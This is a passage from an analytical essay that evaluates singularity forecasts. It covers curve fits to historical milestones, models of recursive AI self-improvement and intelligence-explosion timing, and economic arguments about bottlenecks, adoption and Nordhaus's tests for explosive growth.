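where ν and β are constants. If ρ is the rate dM/dt, differentiating gives dρ/dt = βρ², and the solution is Korotayev's hyperbola, ρ = 1/(β(T − t)).

The mechanism is plausible, since a steam locomotive combines an engine, wheels and rails. But the model makes M rise with the logarithm of the time left, and selective memory produces the same pattern, so the lists can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Patents provide a partial check because nobody picks them for a chart of world history. In the same paper, the number of US patents grows quickly until about 1860 and exponentially after that, with no sign of a hyperbola. Patent law affects these numbers, but they at least show that a long record of invention need not imply a date for a singularity.

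Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity disappears if milestones arrive one at a time. Starting from the 45-year gap before the internet, they calculate the next gaps as 30 and 20 years, which puts milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the supposed singularity of 2058. However, each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series adds up to only 133 years. Their calculation therefore delays the singularity to about 2103 rather than eliminating it.

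They are on firmer ground when they warn that the date depends on where the data end. They recall the 1960 population paper's exercise about Charlemagne and Napoleon, though they describe its margins of error, 300 and 30 years, as the time each man would have expected to wait. The exercise also works with milestones. On Korotayev's curve, each gap implies a date:

T = year of the earlier milestone + 2.054 × gap

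An observer in AD 800 with Modis's list up to that time would get singularity dates of 3515, 2166 and 1611 from the last three gaps. The last three gaps on the full list give 2030, 2003 and 2042. Real scholars in AD 800 would have done worse, because someone in our own time chose the events on Modis's list, and their own list would have included far more from the eighth century.

### Which milestones have fallen due?

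Modis fitted two curves to the complexity values of his original list. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is less than half as long. Complexity therefore grows exponentially with the number of milestones, not with time. The gaps add up to a finite time, so the fit implies that infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2022. In the logistic fit, the complexity added by each milestone peaks around the time of the internet and then declines, so the gaps get longer again.

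| Forecast | Next milestone after 1995 | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 2009 | 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola ending in 2029 | 2012 | 2020, 2024 |
| Combination model, with corrected calendar | 2025 | 2045 |
| Logistic fit | 2033 | 2078, 2146 |
| Logistic fit to the newer list | 2023 (AI, already counted) | 2050 to 2052, 2085 to 2092 |

In his 2022 paper, Modis wrote that none of the exponential fit's five milestones had appeared. In 2025 he decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, comparable to the internet. The year 2023 is 14 years after the exponential fit's date for its first milestone and ten years before the logistic fit's.

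A supporter of the exponential fit could propose the smartphone or gene editing as missing milestones, and Modis has no fixed rule for excluding them. But the fit requires infinitely many milestones by 2022, which no list can supply, so it has failed. The same test will apply to Korotayev's hyperbola in 2029.

The logistic fit still holds, but the evidence for it is not strong. The two curves describe most of the data about equally well and differ clearly only at the last point. The peak has also moved from about 1995 in the original fit to about 2016 in the new one, close to the end of the data each time. Modis takes this to confirm that complexity is at its maximum. It could also mean that compilers are slow to recognise the newest milestones, which would make the latest gaps look too long. He answers that people recognised the internet and AI at once.

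Modis and Korotayev both reject Kurzweil's conclusion from such charts. Korotayev interprets the date in the late 2020s as a turning point after which development slows, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also predicts that the trend will break, as population growth did. A slowdown is more believable than an infinite number of milestones, but it doesn't follow from the fitted curve, because a hyperbola has no turning point. As Bellina and colleagues note, the models also leave out whatever would limit growth.

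### Running the line backwards

A trend line that can date future events should also give plausible dates when extended into the past. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured an organism's complexity by the length of its working DNA, excluding repeats, and plotted it on a logarithmic scale against the time when each major group appeared. The points lay near a straight line, with complexity doubling every 376 million years. Extended backward, the line reaches a single base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, although the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old.

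Sharov and Gordon accept this result and conclude that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth as bacterial spores. Other biologists have suggested a simpler explanation, that genomes grew faster at first because early organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon reply that growth should have been slower, because early life lacked efficient ways to copy genes and make its own raw materials. Their chemical argument is reasonable, but it can't establish a growth rate for more than five billion years from which there are no data.

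They apply the same method to science. The number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and extending that trend backward puts the first paper in about 1710, which they note was Isaac Newton's time. The Royal Society in London had been publishing a scientific journal since 1665.

Sharov and Gordon, however, are sceptical about the singularity. They think a forecast is flawed if it relies on a single technology such as computer speed. They estimate from papers and patents that the complexity of civilisation doubles about every 20 years, far more slowly than computing power, and they see no sign that machines will replace people. They also expected further progress in computing to be less revolutionary because computing power was no longer the main bottleneck. That prediction now looks mistaken, because AI developers went on to make large gains by using much more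 computing power.

They expect the 20-year doubling time to stay stable, as the doubling time of genomes did for billions of years. Yet in their account the doubling time fell from 376 million years for genomes to about 3 million years for brain size, 825 years for the number of Chinese characters and 20 years for modern civilisation. Each drop came when they switched to a new quantity, and their method cannot rule out another switch.

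## Would AI that does research bring the date forward?

AI that does research would probably bring forward any date that depends on better AI, because it adds to human research effort. It would set off an explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up by itself, only if the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A rough calculation from September 2026 puts this feedback at a little over half the strength needed for that.

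People did nearly all the research behind the trends of the past century, so those trends can't show what would happen if machines did the research instead. I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument doesn't imply a date, though, because it doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design.

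Yudkowsky put numbers on the idea in his 1996 essay. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that AIs running on those computers do the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one year, and the two years after that in six months:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in the chip industry each one has taken more researchers than the last. It also assumes that thinking is the only part of the process that takes time.

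### When does feedback produce an explosion?

Growth economists use a formula that allows for ideas getting harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, since doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

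Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort, and that effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software, so E = kA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's series is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. Kremer's model of population has the same kind of loop, with people in place of AI. When Kurzweil told Yudkowsky that machines would have to do research just to keep Moore's law on track, he was in effect describing the case where λ equals β.

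If A is growing at a rate g when AI takes over, the date of the explosion is

1 / ((λ − β) · g)

away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which makes g about 1.1. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, the wait is then four and a half years. If it exceeds β by 0.05, the wait is 18 years, and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, which would be very hard to tell from steady exponential growth. An error of 0.05 in either exponent could remove the explosion altogether.

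The wait begins only when AI does all the research, so anyone who wants a calendar date still has to predict when that will happen. Such predictions usually rely on trends such as the length of tasks AI can complete. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Estimates of the exponents

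Clark was also one of 22 authors who applied this model to AI in September 2026. Alan Chan was the lead author, and the others included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their case. Only thousands of people now research the most advanced AI, but AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

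Their central estimates, which Li and colleagues quote, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and his co-authors start with software quality doubling every 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.76, times as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then roughly ten times as fast as at the start. The infinitely many doublings after that would fit into less than two months, which the paper treats as the point where the model breaks down.

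The first 17 months would be less dramatic than their ending. They would bring nine doublings, which would take about 40 months at the original pace.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call r, from past growth more easily than they can estimate either exponent. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. An explosion requires r to be greater than 1, but its date depends on the difference between the exponents. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the time to reach infinity would rise from 17 months to 23.

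Estimates of r differ widely. As 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Chan and his co-authors cite studies of three areas of AI research with central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9. They also use an estimate with a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values too low for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing chips have all roughly tripled each year. But they don't know how AI companies divide their research spending, and their estimate of algorithmic progress was published in 2024.

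### How precise could the date be?

In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies A, so the next arrives sooner on average. With or without this randomness, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the randomness makes the date vary, by an amount that depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, and gives all times in months from full automation.

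| Gain from each improvement | Average wait for explosion | 90% range | Average wait for detection | Average time left after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Short and long waits average out over many small improvements, but if progress comes from a few large ones, the date depends heavily on how long the first two or three take.

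Detection here means distinguishing accelerating progress from steady exponential progress with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The imaginary observer sees every improvement, and knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would raise it. Even so, the observer needs to see nine improvements if each one doubles the quality of the software, and by then the explosion is on average less than two months away. Real observers would probably need longer, because they see papers, product releases and company announcements rather than every improvement.

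This leaves little time to prepare. If each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes a year has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. The calculation by Chan et al. starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short for such a response.

Not knowing the exponents adds more uncertainty. Li and colleagues tried a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 per cent chance of an explosion. If one occurs, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because λ might be only barely greater than β. Li and colleagues stress that these figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

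The formula E = kA also assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but developers need months to train and deploy a new system. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite at a finite date. Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become ten times better would be a hundred times better about six months later, and ten thousand times better about six months after that.

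Companies might also use much of their AI for work other than improving AI. If they always used half of it for other work, the wait would be about 2.6 times as long. To prevent the explosion, they would have to keep raising that share, reaching 47 per cent when the software was ten times better than at the start and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times better.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

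Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In their model, it would do so if

r × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

Each term measures the proportional change in one thing when another improves. They use 1 for r. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time the computing behind a model is multiplied by e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. To meet the condition, each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

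Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

which is about 56 per cent of the required feedback when measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2 to 4 per cent.

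The result depends just as much on r. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, 9 per cent a point would be just enough. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Any speed-up from AI that does research might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, a pattern that has been called a growth spurt.

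Computing power may be another limit. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work rather than on the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Some improvements also help only when developers train larger models, so better algorithms could help little without more chips. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and the 15 per cent threshold does not account for this.

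### Has AI research sped up?

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Both figures come from companies that sell AI, and neither measures how fast research is progressing. For example, an agent can run all day on a task that a person would have finished in an hour or never started.

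Some evidence suggests that AI helps with more than routine coding. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for the 2025 models.

Automating a quarter of the work need not make research much faster. If AI does a share p of the work in no time, and people take as long as before over the rest, research goes

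1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. For 26 per cent, this is 1.35 times. For 90 per cent it is ten times, and for 99 per cent it is a hundred. Most of the speed-up comes near the end of automation, so a small one now is weak evidence against a large one later.

Epoch AI's index does not show a large speed-up so far. It rose by about 12 points a year in the months before GPT-5 came out and by about 16 a year from then until GPT-6 Astra, so the pace increased by roughly a third. Developers were also using more computing power, which could account for all of the speed-up.

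AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The companies could also give randomly chosen teams extra AI labour or computing power and compare the results, though this would be expensive.

### Thorstad's objections

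The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the rapid growth that others expect to follow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives an example from Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need many excellent reasons, not just a few suggestive considerations.

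Defenders can reply that a much smaller acceleration would still matter enormously. The argument Chan and his co-authors make requires only that years of progress happen in months. On the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, their nine doublings would add about 41 points to Epoch's index, compared with the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and we can't tell from an index of test results whether 41 points would be enough for that.

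His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. For example, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same problem.

The model already includes this difficulty as β. Progress accelerates only if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and one of Thorstad's own examples weakens his case. The 18-fold rise in research effort that sustained Moore's law until 2014 amounts to just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, as it rises with software quality in the model, progress would have accelerated sharply. This example doesn't establish r for AI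 software, but it shows that an explosion is possible even when research productivity falls steeply.

Thorstad's point is stronger over many rounds of improvement. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds, and r may fall as software gets closer to the best that is possible. Chan and his co-authors agree that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so they and Thorstad disagree mainly about how far AI would get before then. The exponents from past research can't settle that because they come from software far below any such limit.

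Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would limit machines' progress. If an algorithm has ten equally slow parts and engineers can speed up only nine of them, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies to research that needs people for a tenth of the work. This is a sound objection to Good's "unquestionably", and Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's inference for similar reasons. With a permanent bottleneck, growth would settle at a new, faster rate instead of accelerating toward infinity. But a tenfold speed-up would still cut the wait for AI software from 20 years to two.

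## How fast would the world change if the trends held?

If the trends held, the world would probably change faster than it does now, but by much less than the fastest-growing technologies suggest. Estimates of the speed-up range from ten to ten thousand times the usual pace. But most things that affect daily life also depend on slower steps such as building, testing and getting permission. Economic figures so far show no clear sign of even a tenfold speed-up.

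### What does a century of progress contain?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that developments people had thought might take "a million years" would probably happen in the next century. That is a speedup by a factor of 10,000, but he didn't list the developments or explain how to count them. The million-year figure comes from people's expectations, and nobody has measured how much a technological civilisation achieves in that time.

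In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for a smaller and more definite claim, that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Both are researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought adds in its newsletter that the acceleration may begin before 2030.

To show what this would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Since people would not think any faster, they also suggest imagining the century at its normal length, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

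Their list of the century's achievements includes penicillin, quantum theory, the internet and logical positivism. These have no common unit, so their calculation uses research effort, which is easier to measure. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, or roughly 50-fold in a century. They estimate that it would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. The increase must be larger because the research has only a tenth as long to produce results.

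AI could supply this growth. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of copies each unit of computing power can run at a given level of ability grows tenfold, so the total number of copies grows 25-fold a year. Once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, even fivefold yearly growth would multiply research effort by about ten million in a decade. In their model, that produces more than 300 years of progress, before they allow for experiments and equipment.

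The calculation applies only once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades, but counting copies of an AI can't establish that it will happen by then.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that once people could stack atoms, fifty years might bring more change to daily life than all the time since the late Middle Ages.

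| Author | Claim | Compression | What the author counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1986 | About 500 years in 50 | 10 | Effects on people's lives |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | 100 years in 10 | 10 | Discoveries and technologies |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 20,000 years in 100 | 200 | Replacements of major technologies |
| Vinge, 1993 | A million years in 100 | 10,000 | Developments people thought remote |

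Even effects on people's lives are hard to compare. Minsky thought aeroplanes had changed life less than railways and cars, because planes cut journeys from days to hours, while railways and cars cut them from weeks to days. He is right if we count the time saved, but planes sped up journeys by a larger factor, 24 (days to hours) compared with seven (weeks to days).

Economic output is an imperfect measure, but at least it allows a check. Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year, which multiplies it by

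1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2

in a century. Fitting that into a decade would take growth of about 22 per cent a year. The larger claims can't refer to output at all. Twenty thousand years of 2 per cent growth would multiply it by about 10¹⁷², and a million years by about 10⁸⁶⁰⁰, both far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

### Machines that copy themselves

The fastest growth anyone in this debate has described comes from self-copying machines. Drexler imagined an assembler of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy then makes copies of its own. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings:

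2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If the machines are mostly carbon, all 69 billion weigh about 1.4 milligrams. But they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours, and as much as the Earth after about 38. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

Bacteria already grow this way. In a rich broth, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so one cell can become a billion in ten hours. *E. coli* has never taken over the planet because each colony soon uses up the food it can reach. After that, the colony can grow only as fast as new food arrives.

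Heat would become a problem too. If placing each atom released 2 electronvolts, about as much as the hydrogen reaction in the 2025 experiments with a tunnelling microscope, a tonne of assemblers would give off 16 megawatts. After about 24 hours, the colony would release heat as fast as humanity now uses energy, and less than four hours later its heat output would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

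Copying errors would slow growth from the start. At Merkle's failure rate of one in a billion operations, only 37 per cent of copies would be perfect. If the faulty copies did nothing, the number of working machines would grow by 37 per cent every 1,000 seconds instead of doubling. After ten hours there would be about 80,000 working machines instead of 69 billion.

Nobody yet knows whether an assembler can be built, and even a billion of them would be of little use until someone had designed something for them to build. People would then have to test the products, and governments would have to allow them. Vinge thought laws would not hold back technology for long, because any country or company that ignored them would gain a large advantage. His argument is more convincing for secret military research than for medicines or power stations, which companies can't sell or build in secret.

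### What happens when one part stays slow?

Suppose that 90 per cent of the work needed to make something becomes 100 times faster, and the other 10 per cent doesn't speed up. The whole job then takes

0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109

of the original time, so it gets done about nine times faster. The part that hasn't changed now takes up 92 per cent of the time. Making the fast part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the overall gain only from 9.2 to 9.9. Doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to 17.

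The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in a 2017 paper on AI and growth. They describe production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. If every task remains necessary, the ones that machines can't do will limit growth, however cheap the rest become. Spending also shifts towards tasks where productivity grows slowly. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to a few per cent of rich economies.

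The strength of this effect depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If fast tasks produce x times as much as before and slow tasks y times as much, a standard formula gives

output = (0.9 · x^ρ + 0.1 · y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table sets x at 100 and y at 1.

| Elasticity, σ | How well fast tasks make up for slow ones | Total output |
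|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 1 |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 9.2 |
| 1 | Fairly well | 63 |
| Infinite | Perfectly | 90 |

At 0.5, the formula is the same as the time calculation above, so output can never grow more than tenfold, but at 1 or higher there is no such limit. The same improvement in AI could therefore have almost no effect on output or multiply it 90-fold, and we can't tell which from a trend in AI performance alone.

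Aghion, Jones and Jones allow for explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one way this might happen, in which production generates data, data makes machines more productive, and people invest in more machines, which produce more data. More data or more machines alone would give only limited growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date. This happens even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the last, because machines eventually become able to replace people completely within each task. The result depends on the model's assumption that machines can eventually learn every essential task.

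### Could AI speed up the slow parts too?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow research, but they doubt that this would prevent a century of progress in a decade. One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to make up for them.

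This treats the fields as perfect substitutes, as in the last row of the table. That may be reasonable for counting discoveries, but a century's worth of progress in mathematics does little for a patient waiting for a new medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and seven years to test in people. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster and testing takes as long as before, the first new drug still takes just over seven years. The argument is therefore better evidence for fast discovery than for fast changes in daily life.

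They also argue that AI would make better use of experiments. It could plan each one in great detail, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. People whose desk work AI had taken over could run more experiments at once. If everyone moved to the remaining tenth of the work, and ten times as many people could do it ten times as fast, the earlier calculation would become

1 / (0.01 + 0.009) ≈ 53

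This is a large improvement on nine, and I think it is the best reason to doubt that bottlenecks will stay where they are. But it works only for tasks that people can divide up. A study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years will take at least five years, however many people work on it.

To be cautious, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that these obstacles raise the required growth in research effort tenfold, to about 10,000-fold in a decade. The ten-million-fold growth in their slow scenario is still 1,000 times more than this. But the allowance is valid only if enough extra thinking can always make up for a delay. If σ is 0.5, raising the output of the fast tasks from 10,000 to ten million times its old level adds only about 0.1 per cent to total output.

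Industrial production might speed up as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve robots until they can mine materials, assemble parts and build more factories and robots. Industry could then grow without waiting for human workers. If it doubled its equipment every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. That is far slower than Drexler's assembler, but much faster than any economy has ever grown.

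They expect a gradual start because people would have to build the first robots, and they compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They hope that robots will get cheaper as solar panels did. Since 1976, the price of panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell by about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity, but the whole decline took nearly half a century.

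Even when a technology works and is cheap, people may be slow to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and adopting those products widely. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, and in areas such as medicine it is slow partly because mistakes can kill people.

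Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and retrained their staff, which took about forty years.

AI might shorten this process too. It could help managers reorganise their firms, and new companies that use AI for most of their work could take customers from slower rivals. Unlike a motor, software can reach millions of users in a day. But those users still need to learn what to trust it with, and a company with no human staff would still deal with human customers, courts and regulators. For most of the economy, the change therefore seems likely to take more than a year or two but less than forty years.

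### Has it started?

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has sped it up more than most work. In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching increase in downloads. These numbers fit the bottleneck calculation if writing code is about 36 per cent of the work of releasing software. If that part becomes 2.8 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole becomes

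1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

times faster. Other explanations are possible, though. Programmers may be writing more code for each release, or more code that nobody needs.

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If it keeps gaining half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80 per cent in nearly ten years. If growth instead follows an S-curve through the same two points, it will take about seven. A firm that uses AI once a fortnight counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so these figures probably overstate how much work has changed.

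Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise US productivity, or output per hour of work. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argues that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms are reaching the "harvest phase" of a J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On this view, a new technology at first seems to make firms less productive because they spend time and money on training and reorganisation, and the benefits show up in the figures later.

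*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* published in The Nightly, estimates that productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, just below the long-run average of 2 per cent. It also cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for about 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Building data centres raises output even if nobody has yet become more productive by using AI.

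CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* looking at output as well as productivity. It says output grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, well above its usual 3 per cent, and productivity rose with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity rose mainly because hours worked fell faster than output. CSIS thinks the recent figures look more like those of 2009 than of the 1990s.

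This dispute matters less to the question of pace than it seems. Even if productivity grew at 4 per cent a year, twice its long-run average, it would rise by only 48 per cent in a decade. Fitting a century of ordinary growth into a decade would multiply it about sevenfold.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that economic growth would make the "mountain of debt" of the time look like a molehill by 2040. More than half of that period has passed, and US government debt has grown from about 60 per cent of annual national output to about 120 per cent.

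### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) asked what early signs should appear in economic data if machines were about to make growth explode. Machines would have to become good substitutes for workers, so the owners of machines should receive a growing share of all income. Productivity and wages should rise faster and faster. Machines should get much cheaper and more numerous, and information technology should make up an increasing share of their total value.

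An online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six such tests. Productivity and wage growth were slowing. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and the total stock of capital was shrinking slightly relative to output. Only the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of information technology in the capital stock were clearly moving towards the levels that a singularity requires. At the rates Nordhaus found, both would take a century or more to reach them, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

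The estimate of a century is itself an extrapolation. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate a rise of 50 points would take 100 years. If the yearly gain doubled every ten years, it would take about 30. Nordhaus's data also predate the recent AI boom. His tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by then, but they may be of little use for predicting a change that starts only when machines can do most of the work.

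One participant in the discussion made the related objection that Nordhaus relied on a fairly short run of data and strong assumptions about how technology affects the economy. They still counted the results as evidence against an early singularity, and put the probability of a singularity before 2100 at somewhat under 50 per cent on economic grounds alone.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned the tests into a regular check. It starts from the six indicators in Nordhaus's published article, sets rules for what counts as weak or strong evidence of a takeoff on each, and records the results over time. It uses several indicators so that one unusual figure doesn't decide the outcome. The lab warns that these signs would not prove that explosive growth was coming. For example, owners of capital might receive a larger share of income because a few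 large companies face less competition.
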